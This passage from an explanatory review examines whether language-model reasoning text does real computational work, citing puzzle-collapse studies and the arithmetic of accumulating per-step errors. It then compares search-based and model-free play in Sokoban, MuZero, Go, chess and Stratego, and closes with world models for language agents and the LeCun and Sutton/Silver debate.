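The first objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger River Crossing puzzles. They also dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most models failed by nine disks, far below the limit, as Lawsen concedes. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. The program is also less impressive than it sounds, because solutions to Hanoi are common in textbooks and online.

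Accuracy can collapse suddenly on larger puzzles without a sudden failure of reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, it completes the 31 moves for five disks 73 percent of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 8 percent of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, which ruled out a memorized answer. Accuracy fell with the number of moves, much as it would if small random errors were adding up.

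Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose its most likely next token. That removes randomness, but the model can still miscalculate a move. Their better counterexample is River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four. Neither output limits nor a low error rate per move can explain that, so the model probably planned badly on this puzzle.

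### Newer models on long puzzles

Newer models have continued to fail on large puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, including Hanoi and River Crossing. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply, often by more than 50 percent, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning algorithmically. However, their own formula for success, pᴸ for L steps that each succeed with probability p, implies a steep decline even for a model that follows the right algorithm but occasionally makes a mistake.

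In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested newer models on a different task. Each model gets the known terms of a logical formula and 32 examples, and has to find the next term. More known terms mean more calculation, but the method stays the same. A random guess is right 1 time in 220.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Opus 4.8, no code | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
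|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The models had to know the method to write a working program, but they failed when they had to carry it out by hand over a long calculation. This supports Lawsen's distinction between finding a solution and writing out every step. The models could not have copied a textbook answer, because the formulas were random. Koplow and colleagues also cite reported solutions of open mathematical problems as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

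Stronger models have appeared since both studies, and they probably fail only at larger problem sizes. But there is little reason to expect that the limit has disappeared for long calculations without code.

### Counting letters on paper

Models do appear to carry out the steps described in some of their reasoning text. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. At the end of the same conversation, each model answered either directly or after thinking.

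The researchers used regression to estimate how much a letter at each position affected the answer. A correct count gives every position equal weight. The direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters and were generally no better than guesses. With thinking, the weights were nearly equal and the answers improved.

In the reasoning examined, the models went back over the letters and wrote down running counts. Most of the final answer's attention still went to letters at the two ends of the sequence, but some went to the written counts. The models seem to have used the text to gather evidence that they had failed to combine when answering directly. But attention doesn't show what determines a network's answer. A stronger test would be to change one of the written counts and check whether the answer changes. The study also didn't isolate the effect of reward training, so it can't show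 that outcome reward taught the models to count this way.

### What counts against thinking

Three interventions together can distinguish between the possible roles of a piece of reasoning.

| Cut the text | Replace it with filler of the same length | Change one step | Likely role of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No effect | No effect | None |
| Worse answers | No effect | No effect | Extra computation |
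| Worse answers | Worse answers | Answer changes as the new step implies | The steps it describes |
| Worse answers | Worse answers | Answer changes in some other way | Information in a form readers can't take literally |

Only the first row is evidence against thinking in Hanna and Corrado's sense. The clearest example is the group of ReasoningGym tasks where cutting the reasoning text barely changed the answer and models without reasoning learned just as well.

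The results with dots and swapped mazes are evidence against reading the text literally. But a model that writes dots and then answers better has still changed its own state to its advantage, which is all the definition of a thought action requires. Brauer and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5, when told not to reason in words, usually produced the filler itself. Writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7 to 45.8 percent.

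The collapse on large puzzles shows that written thinking has limits, but not that it is an illusion. In Apple's experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more medium-sized puzzles with thinking than without it.

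## When does an explicit model or search still do better?

Search usually makes a trained game-playing network stronger if there is time to run it, but the gain varies widely. Many well-known comparisons don't test model-free learning, because their networks learned from search. An explicit model seems to help most when real experience is scarce, the goal or rules change, rewards are rare, or mistakes are permanent.

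### Hard Sokoban levels

Guez and colleagues found that a search program solved more of their hardest Sokoban levels than a DRC did, but took more than 12 times as long. The DRC, which had nine layers, ran one tick per move and had trained for a billion steps, solved 80 percent of the levels in under 48 minutes. Levin tree search, guided by a smaller, one-layer DRC, solved 94 percent in 10 hours.

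The choice of levels probably favours search a little. Guez and colleagues trained another DRC until it solved about 85 percent of a mixture of easier levels, then kept 3,332 new levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. The resulting set therefore overrepresents any weaknesses that DRCs share.

Levin tree search uses the exact rules of Sokoban to try moves without making them, but it depends heavily on the network that guides it. If a solution has d moves, and the network's policy would play all of them with probability π, the search examines at most about d / π positions before it finds a solution. For a 50-move solution, that limit is about 10,000 positions if the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, but over 3 million if the probability is 0.8. Better model-free training therefore makes the search much faster.

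With a 0.9 chance of getting each move right, a player who kept retrying the level with the same policy would need about 194 attempts on average, or roughly 10,000 moves. The search saves few moves, but its mistakes happen in a simulator, while the player has to restart the level after each one.

A search program with the correct rules can also use extra time to keep examining new positions until it finds a solution. In contrast, the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues studied did slightly worse when it had more than 16 idle steps.

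### What planning adds to MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the 2019 paper that introduced MuZero, describes model-free methods as far behind in games that need precise look-ahead. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed parts of MuZero's search to find out where its advantage comes from.

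During training, MuZero uses search to choose moves, which determine the positions it learns from, and trains its policy to match the search results. After training, it still uses search to choose moves. Hamrick and colleagues tested these uses of search on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robot control. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

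| Use of full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7 |
| Training targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7 |
| Both uses in training | 90.3 |
| Both uses in training, and choosing moves afterwards | 100 |

Search during training produced about four-fifths of the gain over the one-step version. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. Shallow search was often enough, and agents that looked only two steps ahead in training did reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban.

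The one-step version still uses a learned model, so its score doesn't show how well a model-free agent would do. Full MuZero solved 97 percent of its Sokoban levels, and the DRC solved 99 percent of ordinary ones, though training conditions differed between the two studies.

More search could even make MuZero worse. Raising the budget to 625 simulations per move after training lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the model with an exact simulator gave only about 2 points more than the normal agent. When Hamrick and colleagues used breadth-first search, which tries every move however unlikely, performance collapsed, even with the simulator. They suggest that the agent's estimates of how good a position is were unreliable after moves the policy rarely made, which would limit the benefit of even an accurate model.

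They also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Mini PacMan and tested them on new ones. Planning with the simulator helped somewhat, especially after training on few mazes, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new kind of maze. This weakens the common argument that planning is what lets an agent handle new situations. An agent may not need a model if its policy and value estimates already generalize well, and a model may not make up for estimates that generalize badly. However, all the agents had a large, fixed amount of training, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model reduces the experience an agent needs.

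### Go and chess without search

Go and chess programs play much worse without search. In Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. The network's rating was still close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that had used search to defeat the European champion.

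*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a similar gap for another Go program, KataGo. Without search, its network plays like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738. When it searches with 512 simulations per move, its estimated rating is about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) trained a small network for two and a half days on eight GPUs. The network's rating against a fixed version of the chess program Stockfish was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 searches added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. Even with 100,000 searches, a move took an estimated five seconds or less.

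All three networks learned from search, so they aren't examples of model-free learning. Suppose AlphaGo Zero's network initially gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 40 percent, but the search runs 200 simulations on A and 600 on B. Training then pushes the network towards 25 percent for A and 75 percent for B. The network gradually learns to predict the search's results, so its strength without search comes partly from planning during training.

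The comparison may also exaggerate what search adds, since nobody trained these networks to play without it. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that a policy trained to guide search isn't necessarily the best one for choosing a move directly. It also learned from positions reached by a stronger player, and may reach different ones when it plays alone. They therefore further trained a strong network from the chess project Leela Chess Zero through self-play without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, but its playing strength barely changed.

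This suggests the mismatch isn't the main reason for the gap, although about 2,000 training steps may have been too few to correct it. A better test of model-free learning would be to train two networks from scratch with the same amount of compute, one with search and one without.

Imitating a search program doesn't fully replace it either. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and became very strong but remained weaker than Stockfish. Claims that such networks play at grandmaster level also need some caution, because this transformer was rated 2,895 against people in online blitz but 2,299 in a tournament against chess programs, as Miłosz and colleagues note.

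### Stratego

Stratego is a better comparison because its strongest program trained without search and added search afterwards. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type usually stays hidden until it fights. DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned from self-play without search and reached the top three on the Gravon gaming site.

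Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this ranking overstated DeepNash's strength, because most of the best players had already left Gravon. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the top-ranked players it faced. Their own program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

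Ataraxos first trains a policy by self-play, sampling each move from its network without search. A second network then learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, Ataraxos samples arrangements of those pieces and tries each candidate move in them, using its policy to play both sides for up to 40 moves. It estimates the value of each move from the resulting positions and adjusts the policy for the current turn.

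Search may not account for all of Ataraxos's improvement over DeepNash, because the training method also improved. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, and used about one-thirtieth as many games. Nobody could play the two programs against each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works. The best evidence about search is therefore the comparison within Ataraxos.

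| Program | Game | Rating without search | Rating with search | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| KataGo | Go | about 2,738 | about 4,500 | 512 simulations |
| Braun's network | Chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 2,095 | 2,218 | 1.26 seconds on one GPU |

Ratings from different rows aren't comparable, but the gain in Stratego is clearly much smaller. A lead of 123 points corresponds to an expected score of about 67 percent, and the search uses about 300 times as much computation per move. The gain may be smaller partly because good Stratego play involves some randomness, which compresses the ratings. Ataraxos's search also improves the policy only once, while a deeper search might keep improving it.

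The search has to stay close to the trained policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from it, the rating fell to 1,733, far below what it was without any search. The search was exploiting quirks in its own predictions that didn't hold against other opponents.

In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, the policy without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Against Niemeijer it scored 55 percent, counting draws as half a win, and it later scored 67 percent with search. The difference could be luck over so few games, but it agrees with the ratings. These matches show that a policy trained without search can be superhuman.

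Long-term strategy and hidden information don't by themselves require an explicit model. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a transformer that plays Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. The transformer learned by plain policy gradient from wins and losses, over seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

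### When the reward changes

Sokoban, Go and Stratego keep the same rules and aim from training to testing. When either changes, a planner can have a much larger advantage. Suppose a delivery robot can take a parcel to office A for a reward of 10 or to office B for a reward of 6. A planning robot has a map and a list of the rewards, while a model-free robot has only a learned value for each trip. After each delivery, the model-free robot moves that trip's value one-tenth of the way towards the reward.

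Now office A cuts its reward to 2. As soon as the planner has the new figure, it compares 2 with 6 and goes to B. The model-free robot's value for A falls gradually, and after n more trips it is

2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ.

This drops below 6 only after seven trips, by which time the robot has earned 28 less than it would have at B. If the planner's model doesn't already include the change, the planner needs one bad trip to detect it.

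A model-free robot can take far longer to respond to an improvement. Suppose A still gives a reward of 10, but B's reward rises from 6 to 15. The robot needs six visits to B before its value for B exceeds 10. If it tries B only once in 20 trips, it takes about 120 trips to switch, and if it never explores, it never switches. The planner can switch on its next trip once it knows the new reward. If a corridor closes, the planner can also delete one link from its map and work out a new route.

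A model-free policy can also respond immediately to a change in rewards if it takes the rewards as an input and has trained on many combinations. The DRC handles new walls and box positions in much the same way. A planner has the advantage when training didn't cover the change.

Some explicit models would lose part of this advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that MuZero's model is useful even though it doesn't predict what the agent will see. The model learns to predict only rewards, values and the policy's choices. This saves effort during training, but if the reward changed, the model might lack details that didn't matter for the old goal, and its value estimates, which a short search relies on heavily, would be wrong.

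### Scarce experience and permanent mistakes

Model-free successes in games depend on generating experience very quickly. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion steps, which would take a robot about 6,600 years at one step per second. Straka and colleagues' simulator produces over 40 million frames per second on one GPU. The agent never uses this simulator to choose a move, but it couldn't have learned without it. In such cases people have already written an accurate model of the environment, and training uses it to generate experience.

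Nobody has such a simulator for a robot or a program that works with customers. A learned model can then generate extra practice from limited data, as in Dyna, or help choose actions directly. This is worthwhile when the model is easier to learn than the behaviour. The rules for pushing a box are simpler than a good Sokoban strategy, but predicting a customer's reply may be harder than learning a polite way to respond.

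Rare rewards cause a related problem. If an agent has four possible moves and only one sequence of ten earns anything, random play will find it about once in a million attempts. A planner with the rules can try all the sequences in a simulator before it acts. A model learned from experience may not help, though, because the agent might never have seen the reward and so couldn't predict it without a description of the goal. Training on easier versions of the task or starting from a better policy could also solve the problem without a model.

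The clearest reason to predict before acting is that some mistakes are permanent. The DRC learned Sokoban partly by ruining levels, which did no lasting harm because the next level always started fresh. A robot on a staircase can't learn about falling this way. A planner can reject a dangerous move without making it, but only if its model predicts the danger. A model trained without examples of falls might predict that the robot will keep walking, so the safety benefit depends on good rules, recorded accidents or some other source of knowledge.

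### World models for language agents

Language agents often use outside tools, which makes experience slow and expensive to collect. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) trained language models as world models, which imitate the environments these agents act in. For example, if the agent writes "open the fridge", the world model writes a description of what happens. A masked diffusion model fills in the missing parts of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right like an ordinary language model.

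Deshpande trained the simulators on about 239,000 records of agents at work, then used GRPO to train small language agents in the simulated environments. The agents were tested on three real environments absent from the simulators' training data. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a 1.2-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 5.7 to 53.6 percent after training with the diffusion simulator, compared with about 48 percent after training with a larger left-to-right simulator.

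The diffusion model seems to have produced more useful practice. GRPO learns nothing when all attempts at a task get the same reward, which happened in 34.6 percent of groups with the diffusion model and 47.3 percent with the other simulator. The diffusion model also invented objects less often, but its accuracy declined over long tasks, from 96.8 percent of checks passed in the first five turns to 91.7 percent after turn 25.

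This is evidence that learned models can help language agents during training. After training, the agents chose their actions without consulting the world model, so the results don't show that decision-time planning helps. The main comparisons are with the original agents, supervised training and another simulator. Measuring the world model's value would also require a comparison with agents trained with the same rewards in the real environments. Deshpande notes that earlier simulators had matched real practice, so the main benefits would be lower cost and more variety.

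DeepSeek's failed attempts to use tree search in training suggest that search during language generation has a less convincing record. For exact calculations, letting the model run code may be more practical, as it was in Koplow and colleagues' experiment.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a plausible test of whether agents need world models. It consists of unfamiliar interactive games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. Frontier models scored under 1 percent in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent.

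The setups differ partly in how they handle memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better when the system kept its previous reasoning and condensed old text to make room for more. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent that way, while Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports 99.9 percent for the same model with OpenAI's setup.

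These scores show that current agents can learn the rules of unfamiliar games well enough to win them. An agent that writes down what each action does, then uses those notes to choose its next move, may have built a small model of the game in its reasoning text. But the scores don't show which part of training produced this ability. Pretraining, outcome reward, worked examples and search could all have contributed. The setup comparisons hold the model constant, so they can show how much memory helps, but not whether model-free training was enough.

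### LeCun, Sutton and Silver

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, argues that planning requires a learned world model. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes an agent that predicts the results of possible actions and searches for the sequence with the best predicted results. It learns most of its model by observation, because trial and error takes too many attempts. The agent can later train a fast policy to copy its plans. LeCun also worked on V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system that learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data, which is good evidence that this approach is efficient.

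The best reply to LeCun is the Sokoban network (DRC), which forms and revises plans even though nobody trained it to predict the next board. If an implicit model of how boxes move counts as a world model, LeCun may be right that planning requires a world model, but the agent can learn it from reward. If only a separately trained predictor counts, the DRC is a counterexample. LeCun's argument is more persuasive as a claim about what is practical, because watching video provides far more information than an occasional reward and avoids the damage a robot could cause through trial and error.

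In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that imitating human data limits what AI can discover. They want agents to learn from their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. But they also suggest that an agent could plan by using a world model to predict the effects of its actions. They disagree with LeCun more about where knowledge and goals should come from than about whether planning is useful.

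The strongest objection to their proposal is that experience outside a simulator is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated around 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. A failed proof uses only computing time, and the checker shows immediately whether a proof is valid. But it might take months to learn whether a health assistant's advice worked, and the assistant can't reset the patient and try again.
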